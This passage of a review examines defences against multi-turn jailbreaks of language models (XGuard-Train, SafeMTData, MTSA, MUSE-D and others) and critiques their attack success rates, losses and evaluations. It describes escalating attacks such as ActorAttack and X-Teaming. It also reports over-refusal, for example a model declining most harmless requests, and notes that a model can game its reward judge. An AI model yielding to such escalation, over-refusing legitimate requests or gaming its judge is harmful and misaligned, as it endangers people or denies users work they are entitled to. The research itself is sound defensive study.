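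Rahman and colleagues trained their own models on a subset of 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations mixed with Tulu-Mix, a general collection of instructions and answers. The ratio they used is unclear. They write that they combined Tulu-Mix with XGuard-Train "in a 1:2 ratio", which literally means twice as much safety data as general data. But they also say they were following established practice and cite the work on circuit breakers, from which Ren and colleagues took the opposite ratio. The opposite ratio would give four times as much general data per refusal. When Miah and colleagues rebuilt the model as a baseline in 2026, they followed the literal reading and combined 20,000 XGuard-Train conversations with 10,000 from Tulu-Mix. If Rahman and colleagues used the opposite ratio, the rebuilt model probably refuses more often than the original.

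### Each model against the other's attack

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in three ways: on Tulu-Mix alone, on Tulu-Mix with SafeMTData, and on Tulu-Mix with XGuard-Train. The models trained on Tulu-Mix alone are the control the earlier experiment lacked. They attacked all the models with X-Teaming and ActorAttack, and tested them on DAN ("do anything now"), a set of single-message jailbreaks.

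| Model | Added safety data | X-Teaming ASR (%) | X-Teaming ASR, larger budget (%) | ActorAttack ASR (%) | DAN ASR (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 80.5 | – | 44.0 | 2.3 | 59 |
| | SafeMTData | 49.1 | 93.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 57 |
| | XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 52.2 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 79.2 | – | 21.4 | 1.0 | 70 |
| | SafeMTData | 77.4 | – | 8.8 | 4.3 | 33 |
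| | XGuard-Train | 40.9 | – | 18.2 | 1.6 | 63 |

Rahman and colleagues report two sets of X-Teaming figures for the trained Llama models. Their discussion gives 49.1% for SafeMTData and 22.6% for XGuard-Train. Their results table gives 93.7% and 52.2%, with a note that these come from a stronger version of the attack, which allows 50 plans per request and longer conversations. The control's 80.5% has no such note, so a reader who looks only at the table might conclude that SafeMTData made the model more vulnerable. They do not state which budget produced the lower pair, but it was presumably the standard one of ten plans and seven turns.

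Each model resisted the attack that supplied its training data better than the other model did. ActorAttack succeeded in 8.9% of attempts against the SafeMTData model and 18.9% against the XGuard-Train model, while X-Teaming succeeded more often against the SafeMTData model. Averaged over the two attacks, the attack success rate was 29.0% for SafeMTData and 20.8% for XGuard-Train. The "28.3% improvement" in the paper's introduction is the relative difference between these averages. With the stronger attack, the averages rise to 51.3% and 35.6%, so both models look far less safe, although the relative difference is nearly unchanged.

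Nearly all of the percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests. If that is the test size, the two Llama models differ by about 16 requests on ActorAttack and 42 on X-Teaming. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Outside the two attacks, the results are mixed. Both datasets made Llama more vulnerable to DAN prompts, raising the ASR from 2.3% to 11.3% with SafeMTData and 8.3% with XGuard-Train. On the adversarial prompts of WildGuard, another safety test, Llama's ASR barely changed, from 25.8% to 27.3% with SafeMTData and 23.7% with XGuard-Train. The increase on DAN may be partly due to the training conversations, but they are probably not the main cause. The assistant answers the first message in every conversation and refuses only later, so the model may learn to answer opening messages, but that should have made other single-message attacks more successful too.

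Llama kept its general abilities. Its MMLU score was 65% in all three versions, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose slightly with either dataset. Rahman and colleagues write that Qwen shows similar trends, but its GSM8K score fell from 70% to 33% with SafeMTData and to 63% with XGuard-Train. Qwen probably did not lose half of its arithmetic ability, because its score on MATH, a harder test, rose from 15% to 19% with SafeMTData. It seems more plausible that the model began writing its answers in a way that the automatic scoring failed to recognise. Even so, the GSM8K result does not support the view that this training has no side effects.

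The paper also reports an XSTest error rate, which is 100 minus an accuracy score for refusals. On Llama, it rose from 24.0% to 28.7% with SafeMTData and to 28.0% with XGuard-Train. On Qwen, it fell from 34.9% to 27.8% with XGuard-Train. The score probably covers both safe and unsafe questions. If so, the error rate doesn't show whether a model refuses too much or too little.

### Does variety explain the difference?

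Rahman and colleagues conclude that SafeMTData fits one attack method too closely and that the variety of XGuard-Train gives broader protection. The Llama results offer some support. Both datasets gave protection against attacks not used to build them. Relative to the control, XGuard-Train lowered the ASR of ActorAttack by 57%, while SafeMTData lowered the ASR of X-Teaming by 39%, assuming the standard budget applies to the latter.

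On Qwen, training against one attack gave little protection against the other. XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 18.2%, which would be five requests out of 159, and SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's from 79.2% to 77.4%, or three requests. Either change could be due to chance. XGuard-Train has the better average on Qwen only because it does well against its own attack, X-Teaming, and SafeMTData leads against ActorAttack for the same reason. The variety in XGuard-Train therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make refusals generalize, since it did not make Qwen clearly safer against ActorAttack.

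The average also favours XGuard-Train for a reason unrelated to variety. X-Teaming is the stronger attack, with a success rate of about 80% against both controls, so a dataset that protects against it has more room to lower the average. The X-Teaming paper selects the two attacks and supplies both the test and the winning dataset. This is common practice and no sign of bad faith, but half of the average therefore measures how XGuard-Train performs against the system that generated it. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the user messages in both the training conversations and the test attacks, so a model could benefit from learning that attacker's habits. A third attack, unrelated to either dataset, would have been much more informative.

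Scoring is another concern, because GPT-4o both guides the attack as verifier and decides whether it has succeeded. The attack ends at the first reply that receives a 5. With up to ten plans per request and several replies in each, a judge that occasionally overrates the harm in a reply has many chances to record a false success. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the HarmBench classifier on 84.5% of cases on average, and with Llama Guard 3 on 69.1%. False successes probably inflate the rates for all of the models. The ranking may well stay the same, but the absolute rates are uncertain.

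Attack success also depends on how persistent the attacker is. In a small experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct after training on SafeMTData, success rose from 70.7% with ten attack plans to 97.6% with forty. On the main test, the standard attack broke the same model in 91.8% of cases, compared with 85.5% for the version without that training. The 91.8% is hard to reconcile with the 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same safety data. The two experiments used different base models and perhaps different general data, but the gap is wide enough that 49.1% should not be taken as X-Teaming's general success rate against models trained on SafeMTData.

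The two datasets differ in much more than variety. The XGuard-Train subset has 14,000 conversations, while all of SafeMTData has 1,680. XGuard-Train also covers more kinds of harm, draws on newer target models and contains refusals written in a different style. Ren and colleagues found that going from 500 to 1,680 conversations barely improved protection, which suggests that size alone achieves little, but they tested this only against ActorAttack. Training on 1,680 conversations sampled from XGuard-Train would have removed the difference in size. Generating 14,000 ActorAttack conversations from the XGuard-Train behaviours would have done the same and also held the kinds of harm constant.

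## MTSA: scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

SafeMTData and XGuard-Train are fixed collections of conversations in which another model wrote the replies. A model trained on them learns to copy a refusal at one turn, but not what the attacker would have tried next. *MTSA* (multi-turn safety alignment), which Weiyang Guo and colleagues released in May 2025, trains a model on conversations that the model itself takes part in. It also scores a reply by how the conversation ends, so a refusal scores lower if the model gives in one message later than if it keeps refusing.

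### One round of training

The method first needs an attacker model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr 7B, a small open model, to write a short plan before each message. They produced 400 example conversations from hand-written templates and trained the attacker on the 100 that resembled each other least. The target, which is the model being defended, is either another copy of Zephyr 7B or Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat.

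Training the target then takes five steps:

1. The attacker and the target converse for up to five turns about each of 600 harmful goals.
2. Where the target gave a harmful reply, the researchers obtain a second reply to the same message, written under an instruction to be safe.
3. Both versions of the conversation continue separately to the end.
4. A reward model called ArmoRM scores the two endings, weighing harmlessness against helpfulness.
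5. The target trains on the two replies from step 2, and the difference between the final scores tells it how strongly to prefer one over the other.

Suppose the reading assistant names the murderer at the fourth turn, when the attacker has one question left, and the rewritten reply declines to. In the original conversation, the attacker uses the last question to get the rest of the plot, and the ending scores badly. In the rewritten one, the attacker tries another approach. If the assistant refuses again, the ending scores well and the difference between the two scores is large. If it names the murderer at the fifth turn, both endings score badly and the earlier refusal earns little credit.

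Guo and colleagues run three such rounds. After the first, they stop rewriting replies and instead have the target generate several, keeping those that led to the highest and lowest final scores. They also train the attacker in every round, using ordinary DPO on its own messages, with a reward for harmful results and for variety. To keep the target useful, they include 1,000 harmless prompts from UltraChat in each round, but they do not explain whether these prompts became multi-turn conversations.

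In the first round, every comparison starts from a reply that was already harmful, so the researchers would not rewrite a list of alibis, even if it made the later spoiler possible. MTSA evaluates what follows harmful turns, but at least at first it does not directly teach the model to handle latent-risk turns more carefully.

### A loss that aims at a number

A DPO pair records only which of two replies is better, whereas MTSA also uses the size of the difference. The derivation starts from the same relation between reward and probability as DPO. In place of the reward for a single reply, it uses the score to expect at the end of the conversation if the model gives that reply and then carries on as usual. Subtracting the relation for one reply from that for another in the same context removes the constant $Z(c)$ again. What remains is an equation that the model should satisfy, and the loss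 is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTSA}} = \left[ \frac{1}{\eta}\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_t(y \mid c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid c)}{\pi_t(y' \mid c)} \right) - (R - R') \right]^2$$

In this formula:

- $c$ is the dialogue context at the turn where the conversations split, and $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_t$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round.
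- $R$ and $R'$ are the final scores of the conversations that continued from $y$ and $y'$.
- $1/\eta$ plays the part of $\beta$ in DPO.

The square has to cover the whole expression. The preprint seems to square only the score difference, which would leave the loss without a minimum, because training could keep lowering the loss forever by making $y$ less likely. The conference version of *MTSA* places the bracket correctly.

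Suppose $1/\eta = 0.1$ and the final scores are 0.9 and 0.4, a difference of 0.5. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $(0 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$. The loss reaches zero when the logarithms differ by 5, because $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. The odds of the better reply against the worse one are then about 148 times what they were before training. If training overshoots and the logarithms differ by 10, the loss is 0.25 again.

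DPO has no such stopping point because its loss keeps falling, though ever more slowly, as the gap widens. With final scores of 0.9 and 0.85, MTSA's target gap would be only 0.5, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.6. So when a refusal and a careful answer lead to almost equally good endings, the model learns only a slight preference between them. As with DPO, both replies can still become less likely.

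The final scores are rough estimates because MTSA uses a single continuation for each reply, while an expected score is an average over many. Guo and colleagues chose this because a separate model trained to predict the expected score often does badly on conversations. Over enough pairs, a squared loss should average out the randomness. But when the researchers keep only the highest and lowest scores, some of the top-scoring replies are ordinary ones whose continuation happened to go well. The model then learns a larger gap between replies than the true difference in their expected scores.

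### The case against training on the last turn alone

Many methods train only on the last turn of a conversation because this is simpler. Guo and colleagues object that this causes covariate shift, a mismatch between the contexts in training and those in use. A model that learns only to finish stored conversations isn't trained on the contexts its own earlier replies will create. They add that harm accumulates over a conversation, so correcting only the last turn will generalise poorly.

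Ma and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion and trained only on the direct-harm turn. The two positions are still close, because MTSA's first round also selects turns with a harmful reply, wherever in the conversation they occur. The main difference is that MTSA then continues the conversation to its end.

The experiments do not show whether playing the conversation out to its end improves results enough to justify the extra work. Last-turn training appears in a comparison of the resources used but not in the tables of attack success. A separate chart shows MTSA ahead of SFT, DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO) on safety and helpfulness, but those methods use different losses from MTSA and may also have had a different number of rounds of new conversations.

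MTSA takes modestly more computing than last-turn training. For every 1,792 tokens used in last-turn training, MTSA trains on 1,176 and generates another 982 for the continuations, an increase of 20.4% in total tokens. Guo and colleagues report 16.96% because they divided by the new total. Generating a token takes less computing than training on one, so the increase in computing may be smaller than 20.4%.

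### Three rounds on two old models

The main test uses the attacker from the third round and 200 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. CoSafe is a separate set of multi-turn attacks in which the last question refers to earlier messages. In the XSTest column, lower scores are supposed to be better.

| Target | Rounds | ASR, own attacker (%) | ASR, CoSafe (%) | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
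| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 74.5 | 41.2 | 6.76 | 0.283 |
| | 1 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 6.72 | 0.246 |
| | 2 | 30.5 | 21.8 | 6.74 | 0.235 |
| | 3 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 6.78 | 0.231 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50.5 | 39.4 | 5.64 | 0.340 |
| | 1 | 32.0 | 25.8 | 5.61 | 0.273 |
| | 2 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 5.59 | 0.265 |
| | 3 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 5.57 | 0.252 |

More than half of the improvement against the attacker came in the first round. MT-Bench scores hardly moved, and AlpacaEval changed by about one point. MART, an earlier method that also trains the attacker and target in turn, but on single messages, left Zephyr with an ASR of 48.5% after three rounds. This comparison favours MTSA, whose target had been trained against earlier versions of the test attacker. CoSafe is a more neutral test, and the gap there is smaller, at 18.8% for MTSA against 26.8% for MART.

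The results on attacks that supplied no training data are better evidence. On Zephyr, the success rate of ActorAttack fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of RED QUEEN from 57.5% to 19.5%. With 200 requests, both drops are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

These results may still overstate how well the defence generalises. The instructions for MTSA's own attacker include an example of a police officer investigating a crime, which is close to the detective scripts in RED QUEEN. The harmful goals may overlap too. Guo and colleagues put 317 of AdvBench's 520 requests into the pool of training goals and filtered out the other 203. Unless all 200 test requests came from those 203, some were also training goals. Guo and colleagues do not mention keeping the two sets apart.

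GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. In the paper's own example of a successful defence, the trained target says it cannot endorse unlawful activity but then describes in general terms what criminals do, and the reply gets a 3. ASR can therefore fall while many replies remain partly harmful.

Both targets date from 2023, and newer models have had much more safety training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker is also limited by the coverage and quality of the templates it started from. When they let it talk for eight turns, the harmfulness of the replies peaked at the third turn and then declined steadily, so the target gets little training against slow escalation. The final attacker also never trained against the final target, because both came out of the same last round. Training the attacker for another round against the frozen target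 would have made the test harder. Later researchers have retested MTSA on the same conversations as other defences.

### Did over-refusal rise or fall?

XSTest scores improve for both models, falling from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama 2. But Guo and colleagues write in the text that the third round brought "only a 5.62% increase" in over-refusal. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different measurements.

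The text refers to a chart that shows full refusal, partial refusal and compliance separately for the 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions, but the chart has no printed values, so it cannot directly confirm what the column measures. The column is probably not simply the share of safe questions that the model refused, because each question would then count for 0.004, and neither 0.283 nor 0.231 is a multiple of that.

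The column may instead combine errors on safe questions with errors on unsafe ones. If it is the average of the two error rates and the 5.62% means percentage points, then a fall of about 16 points in harmful compliance and a rise of 5.62 points in false refusals would produce Zephyr's reported improvement. That is plausible after three rounds of safety training. The 5.62% could also be a relative increase, for example from 89 refusals to 94, which would be a tiny change. Either way, the column is not evidence that MTSA reduces over-refusal, and the paper's description of the result suggests an increase.

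### Does looking ahead add anything?

Shimada, Oba and colleagues, a Japanese research group, tested this more directly in March 2026 in *現在と将来の応答の有害性を低減させることによるマルチターン脱獄攻撃の防御手法* ("Defending against multi-turn jailbreaks by reducing the harmfulness of present and future replies"). They kept ordinary DPO but looked ahead to future replies when choosing the preference pairs. They used Chain of Attack, which rewrites each message in response to the last answer.

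At each turn, the target, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten replies. The attacker wrote ten follow-up messages to each reply, and the target answered them all. A reply could be the preferred one in a pair only if it and all ten later answers were harmless. If any of them was harmful, the reply was rejected. From 520 harmful goals, this produced 10,611 pairs. In 8,524 of them, about 80%, both replies were harmless, but at least one of the answers that followed the rejected reply was harmful. Training on these pairs teaches the model the caution at latent-risk turns that MTSA's first round leaves out.

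For comparison, the researchers trained a second model for the same number of steps on pairs chosen only by present harm.

| Training of gpt-oss-20b | Chain of Attack ASR (%) | ActorAttack ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none added | 76.5 | 60.5 |
| present harm only | 74.0 | 58.5 |
| present and future harm | 72.0 | 55.5 |

Looking ahead did best against both attacks, but only slightly. Out of 200 goals, Chain of Attack succeeded on four fewer than with the simpler pairs and ActorAttack on six fewer, differences that could easily be chance. Chain of Attack also needed slightly more messages to succeed, 4.00 on average instead of 3.65. The number did not rise for ActorAttack, and Shimada and colleagues suggest that predicting the next message helps less against an attack planned in advance.

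The labelling method may explain part of this. Suppose each follow-up message has a one in ten chance of drawing out a harmful answer. With ten follow-ups, 65% of such replies would lead to at least one harmful answer and be labelled dangerous, and two equally risky replies would get opposite labels about 45% of the time. Many pairs may therefore reflect no real difference in risk. MTSA's loss could instead use the number of harmful answers out of ten, which would discard less information.

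Over-refusal hardly changed, but it was already very high. Before training, gpt-oss-20b refused 83.4% of a set of harmless requests that are difficult for models, and afterwards it refused 82.0%.

Sata and Nakayama (2026), in *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングによる安全性強化学習* ("Safety reinforcement learning through automated multi-turn red teaming"), use a reward that scores only the current reply, though they cite MTSA as the more far-sighted method. They trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same context and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The contexts came from 8,608 attack conversations of five turns each. The conversations continued even after an attack had succeeded, so the model could learn to recover from an earlier mistake.

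The attack success rate fell from 92.0% to 13.0%. Training on only the first message of each conversation, with the same total number of examples, lowered it to 46.4% at best. The earlier turns clearly helped here, even though no reply was scored by how the conversation ended. This supports training on whole conversations much more strongly than it supports that kind of scoring.

The size of the drop needs some caution, though, because the scoring model was trained to reproduce the verdicts of a Qwen3-8B judge, and the test used the same judge and attack method. Ma and colleagues object to such rewards because the judge's errors become part of the training, and because a model can learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safe. MTSA is less exposed to this problem, since it trains with ArmoRM and tests with GPT-4o. Helpfulness also clearly fell. Qwen3-8B's MT-Bench score dropped from 6.89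 to 6.23, and a Japanese model trained the same way lost about a full point. Sata and Nakayama did not measure over-refusal, and they mention no harmless conversations in the training data.

### Attackers that change during training

MTSA's other main idea is that the attacker should improve along with the target. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by using reinforcement learning to train both an attacker and a target, called the defender. The attacker rewrites a request to disguise its purpose, and the defender answers. Each model in turn is trained with GRPO while the other is frozen. Half of the 30,000 original requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them.

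*MAGIC* also proves that if the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, and a safe refusal is always available, then none of its answers is unsafe. The proof is sound but gives little assurance in practice, because training isn't guaranteed to reach this ideal state, and "safe" means whatever the reward model accepts.

Wen and colleagues describe the method as multi-turn, but the defender trains only on single rewritten messages. For Qwen2.5-7B, this worked very well against disguised single-message attacks. ASR on the adversarial part of the WildGuard test fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, as scored by the same guard model that had supplied the reward. Against X-Teaming, where a request counts as broken if any of ten strategies succeeds, ASR fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. The researchers call this a substantial improvement, but an attacker who tried all ten would still succeed with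 most requests. This result fits the earlier finding that protection against single messages transfers poorly to conversations.

Training against an attacker that also learns seems to have made the defender better at recognizing safe requests but somewhat less safe. With both models learning, as in the full method, the defender answered 94.5% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 81.2% when the attacker was frozen. But the attack success rate on disguised requests from WildJailbreak was also higher, at 19.8% compared with 12.7%. The improvement on safe questions did not hold at every model size. For the 14B model, the full method lowered XSTest compliance from 93.6% to 88.8%.

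*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on actual conversations about images. A second model, the tutor, scores each of the model's replies and writes the next attack message in response. The tutor adapts within a conversation but is not itself trained. Before this stage, the model goes through SFT on 12,934 conversations, including harmless ones.

The reward covers the whole conversation. If $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the scores of the individual replies, it is

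$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the worst reply. With $\lambda = 0.5$, four replies that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 earn $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.4$, while four that all score 0.7 earn 0.7. The average is the same, but a single bad reply is expensive. Training then applies this one reward to all replies in the conversation, so good replies before a failure share the blame for it. MTSA assigns credit more precisely, because its two conversations are identical up to the reply in question.

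On the researchers' own multi-turn test, the share of conversations that passed on safety rose from 12.55% to 55.58% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 24.66% to 64.89% for one with 7 billion. The starting values are low partly because the test also grades style. To pass, replies must average at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the judge gives a correct refusal only 2 if it lectures the user and 0 if it does nothing but refuse. When Hu and colleagues counted only replies with a negative score as failures, the estimated chance of getting through ten turns without a failure still rose sharply, from 9% to 80%.

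In experiments on the smaller model, SFT on conversations raised the pass rate from 12.55% to 41.61%, while SFT on single messages raised it to only 21.77%. Reinforcement learning with the tutor added another 14 points. Removing the tutor's adaptive messages lowered the result by 4.5 points, as did replacing the conversation-level reward. Both the adaptive messages and the conversation-level reward seem to help, but most of the improvement came from ordinary training on good replies in multi-turn contexts.

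The helpfulness score also rose, from 27.13% to 70.27% for the smaller model. However, the judge was instructed not to penalise correct refusals, so much of the increase may reflect better-written refusals. The score does not measure how often the model refuses harmless users.

Results on SafeMT, an independent test set, are less favourable for long conversations. At two turns, training reduced the smaller model's ASR by about three quarters, from 25.55% to 6.15%. At eight turns, it reduced the rate by less than two fifths, from 33.50% to 20.75%, even though the training data included conversations of up to ten turns.

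## MUSE-D: pairs from risky turns that come before the harmful one

MTSA's first round skips early replies that are harmless in themselves, such as the list of alibis in the detective novel example. MUSE-D, a defence from September 2025, builds preference pairs from these turns as well. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine it with an attack, MUSE-A, which supplies the conversations and estimates how dangerous each turn is. They reason that early harmless turns prepare the way for the harmful one, so a model that becomes careful sooner should be harder to lead into a harmful reply.

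### Estimating the risk of a turn

MUSE-A uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It tries many continuations from the same point in a conversation, records how each one ends, and returns more often to those that have worked. For the defence, only the record matters. If $N(c)$ attempts passed through the dialogue context $c$ and $Q(c)$ of them ended in a harmful reply, the estimated risk of that turn is

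$$\text{risk}(c) = \frac{Q(c)}{N(c)}.$$

Suppose 20 attempts passed through the question about alibis, and the assistant went on to name the murderer in 12 of them. The risk is then $12/20 = 0.6$. If this exceeds a threshold, the turn counts as high-risk and goes into the training data, even though the list of alibis doesn't itself reveal the murderer.

Yan and colleagues give the threshold as 5, which can't be right because a share never exceeds 1 and no turn would qualify. They may have meant 0.5 or mistakenly given their judge's cut-off. The judge, GPT-4o, rates replies for safety from 1 to 10, and a rating below 5 counts as a successful attack. Three annotators agreed with its verdicts on 88.8% of 500 replies, but they could read the judge's explanation before deciding, which probably raised the agreement.

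The ratio is also a rough guide to which turns matter. It describes what happens when a persistent attacker continues the conversation, but most readers who ask about alibis never ask for the murderer's name. It also credits every turn on a successful path equally, so if 60% of all attempts at a goal succeed, an opening remark they all share gets a risk of 0.6, even if it contributed nothing. Comparing each turn's risk with that of the turn before it would help to show where the danger rose.

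Having few visits per turn can also make the risk estimates unreliable. A successful attack on Llama 3 8B took about 12 model calls on average. If the search for training data was similarly short, many turns had only a few visits. With three visits, a turn with a true risk of 0.3 would show two or more harmful endings about a fifth of the time.

### Harmful endings and harmless replies

The training data contains two kinds of pair:

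| | Attack endpoint | High-risk earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the whole conversation, followed by the harmful question asked outright | the conversation up to an ordinary-looking question |
| Rejected reply | the harmful answer | the model's original reply, which may be harmless |
| Preferred reply | a safer version by the same model | a more guarded version by the same model |

The endpoint conversations end with the original harmful question, because the search tests the conversation after each reply by asking the model that question directly. In the detective novel example, the last message would be "Who is the murderer?" rather than a question about "the remaining one". The endpoint pairs therefore train a model to keep refusing a direct question after a conversation has led up to it. They train it less on final questions that are themselves disguised, which are common in Crescendo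 and ActorAttack.

For the earlier turns, the model rewrites its own reply under an instruction that includes the hidden harmful question. With that question included, the model can write a guarded reply to a reader who asks about alibis to find out who the murderer is. The training prompt includes only the conversation. If the earlier messages contain no sign of the reader's purpose, the model can learn to produce the guarded reply only by being guarded with everyone who asks such a question. DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected reply, which in this case is a polite and accurate answer.

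Yan and colleagues also did not continue the conversation from the guarded reply, as MTSA would, to check that it ends more safely. In MUSE-A, the target runs without randomness, so it gives one fixed reply in each context, and the risk ratio describes the question and that reply together. A high ratio could mean that the model said too much. It could also mean that the question helped set up the attack whatever the model answered, in which case a more careful reply would make the model less helpful and hardly any safer.

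*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) criticises MUSE-D for often rewriting the turns before the harmful one into refusals when the risk is only latent. The rewriting instruction calls for an answer that stresses safety and steers away from the sensitive question, though not specifically for a refusal. Ma and colleagues applied the released code to their own attack conversations and obtained two sets of pairs. Refusals made up 32% of the preferred replies in one set and 89% in the other.

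### The turn-level objective

Training uses the ordinary DPO loss on both kinds of pair together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MUSE-D}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \quad \text{with} \quad \mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{end}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{risk}}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{end}}$ contains the attack endpoints and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{risk}}$ the high-risk earlier turns. "Turn-level" means that each pair concerns one reply in one context.

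Yan and colleagues write in their introduction that MUSE-D weights training examples by their risk scores, but the printed loss contains no such weights. The risk ratio only determines whether a turn enters the dataset. After that, a turn with a risk of 0.6 counts as much as one with 0.95. Multiplying each pair's loss by its ratio would have given the second turn about 1.6 times the influence of the first. It would also have reduced the damage from a badly chosen threshold, because doubtful turns would have counted less.

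Yan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.4 and made three passes over the data. In the earlier DPO example, $\beta = 0.1$ gave a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. With $\beta = 0.4$, the margin would be 6 and the loss about 0.002. At that point the pair has almost no further effect on the model, so a higher $\beta$ should make the updates shrink sooner and leave the model closer to its frozen copy.

### Does training on earlier turns beat plain DPO?

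Yan and colleagues produced the training data by running MUSE-A against Llama 3 8B with harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They then used the data to train Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B, which is from a different developer. The test requests came from HarmBench. The first three columns of figures show the ASR in percent.

| Model | Training | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | MT-Bench |
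|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none added | 11.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 | 7.14 |
| | DPO | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.96 |
| | MUSE-D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | none added | 11.0 | 13.0 | 44.5 | 7.98 |
| | DPO | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 7.98 |
| | MUSE-D | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none added | 39.0 | 57.0 | 78.5 | 7.96 |
| | DPO | 20.0 | 38.5 | 54.5 | 7.99 |
| | MUSE-D | 16.5 | 14.5 | 47.5 | 7.83 |

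On the two Llama models, plain DPO achieved nearly all of the reduction in ASR that MUSE-D did. Every ASR is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test requests. If so, MUSE-D and DPO differ by at most six requests on Llama 3 8B and three on Llama 3 70B. MUSE-D is ahead in every comparison, so it may have a small real advantage, but no individual difference is convincing.

The only large gap is on Qwen, where ActorAttack succeeded on 38.5% of requests after DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D, a difference of 48 requests. Yan and colleagues report this 24-percentage-point difference as "up to a 24% reduction". The gaps on Qwen against Chain of Attack and MUSE-A are 7 and 14 requests, and either could be due to chance. The evidence for training on earlier turns therefore comes mostly from one attack against one model.

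Even that gap may have another cause, because Yan and colleagues do not describe the data used for their DPO baseline or give the number of pairs for either method. If the baseline used only the attack endpoints, MUSE-D had more pairs as well as pairs from earlier turns. A fair comparison would keep the total number of pairs constant and replace some of the endpoints with high-risk turns. It would also include a run with randomly chosen earlier turns, to test whether the risk ratio picks better examples than random selection does.

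### From Llama to Qwen

Protection transferred well from the small Llama model to the large one. MUSE-A's success rate fell by 96% relative to its starting value on Llama 3 8B and by 88% on Llama 3 70B, although the larger model produced none of the training conversations. On Qwen it fell by only 39%, and the attack still succeeded on nearly half of the requests. Plain DPO shows the same pattern, so the weaker transfer to Qwen probably comes more from the shared conversations or the training settings than from the choice of turns.

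One possible reason is that Qwen would not have written either reply in a pair. Lowering the probability of Llama's harmful answer may do little to lower the probability of Qwen's own version. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that training on pairs a model wrote itself protects it best, which they relate to how closely the data resembles the model's own output. The same reason would also explain the good result on Llama 3 70B if models from one developer write alike.

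However, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports only a slight loss when other models, including Mistral 7B from a different family, were trained on preference data made with Llama 2 7B. This shows that safety pairs made with one model family can work for another, though the result may not apply to gradual escalation because the test categories included changed writing styles, persuasion, encoding and other languages. The training settings could also be at fault, as Ma and colleagues later found that a DPO configuration that worked on a Llama model barely changed Qwen3 8B. The obvious way to decide between these explanations would have been to regenerate the MUSE-D data with Qwen and train Qwen on it.

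On Qwen, MUSE-D lowered the success rate of ActorAttack by 75%, but it lowered that of MUSE-A, the attack that supplied its data, by much less. This is a second puzzle, because the datasets discussed so far mostly protected best against the attack that had supplied them. MUSE-A's search may explain some of the difference, since it can abandon a failing path and try another. If an attacker had ten independent attempts per request, success rates of 78.5% before training and 47.5% after it would correspond to about 14% and 6% per attempt. Training would then have more than halved the success rate of a single attempt, but an attacker who used all ten would still succeed almost half of the time.

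The pattern may also be unstable. *Not All Turns Matter* retrained Qwen2.5 7B on the released MUSE-D data and found the reverse. ActorAttack's success rate fell only from 47.2% to 30.8%, while MUSE-A's fell from 51.6% to 6.3%. The two studies used different judges and probably different attack budgets. Both found that Llama-made pairs give Qwen some protection against both attacks, but they disagree so strongly about which attack it resists better that neither set of figures is strong evidence alone.

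### Jailbreaks in a single message

Yan and colleagues also tested the trained models on four single-message attacks, although the training data was built from conversations. PAIR uses a second model to reword the request repeatedly, CipherChat encodes it, CodeAttack places it in program code, and MultiLingual translates it. Each cell gives the ASR in percent before and after MUSE-D.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
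|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9.5 → 0.0 | 22.0 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 2.0 |
| CipherChat | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 68.5 → 43.0 |
| CodeAttack | 27.5 → 26.0 | 59.0 → 48.5 | 35.5 → 31.5 |
| MultiLingual | 80.0 → 42.5 | 63.5 → 41.0 | 75.0 → 75.5 |

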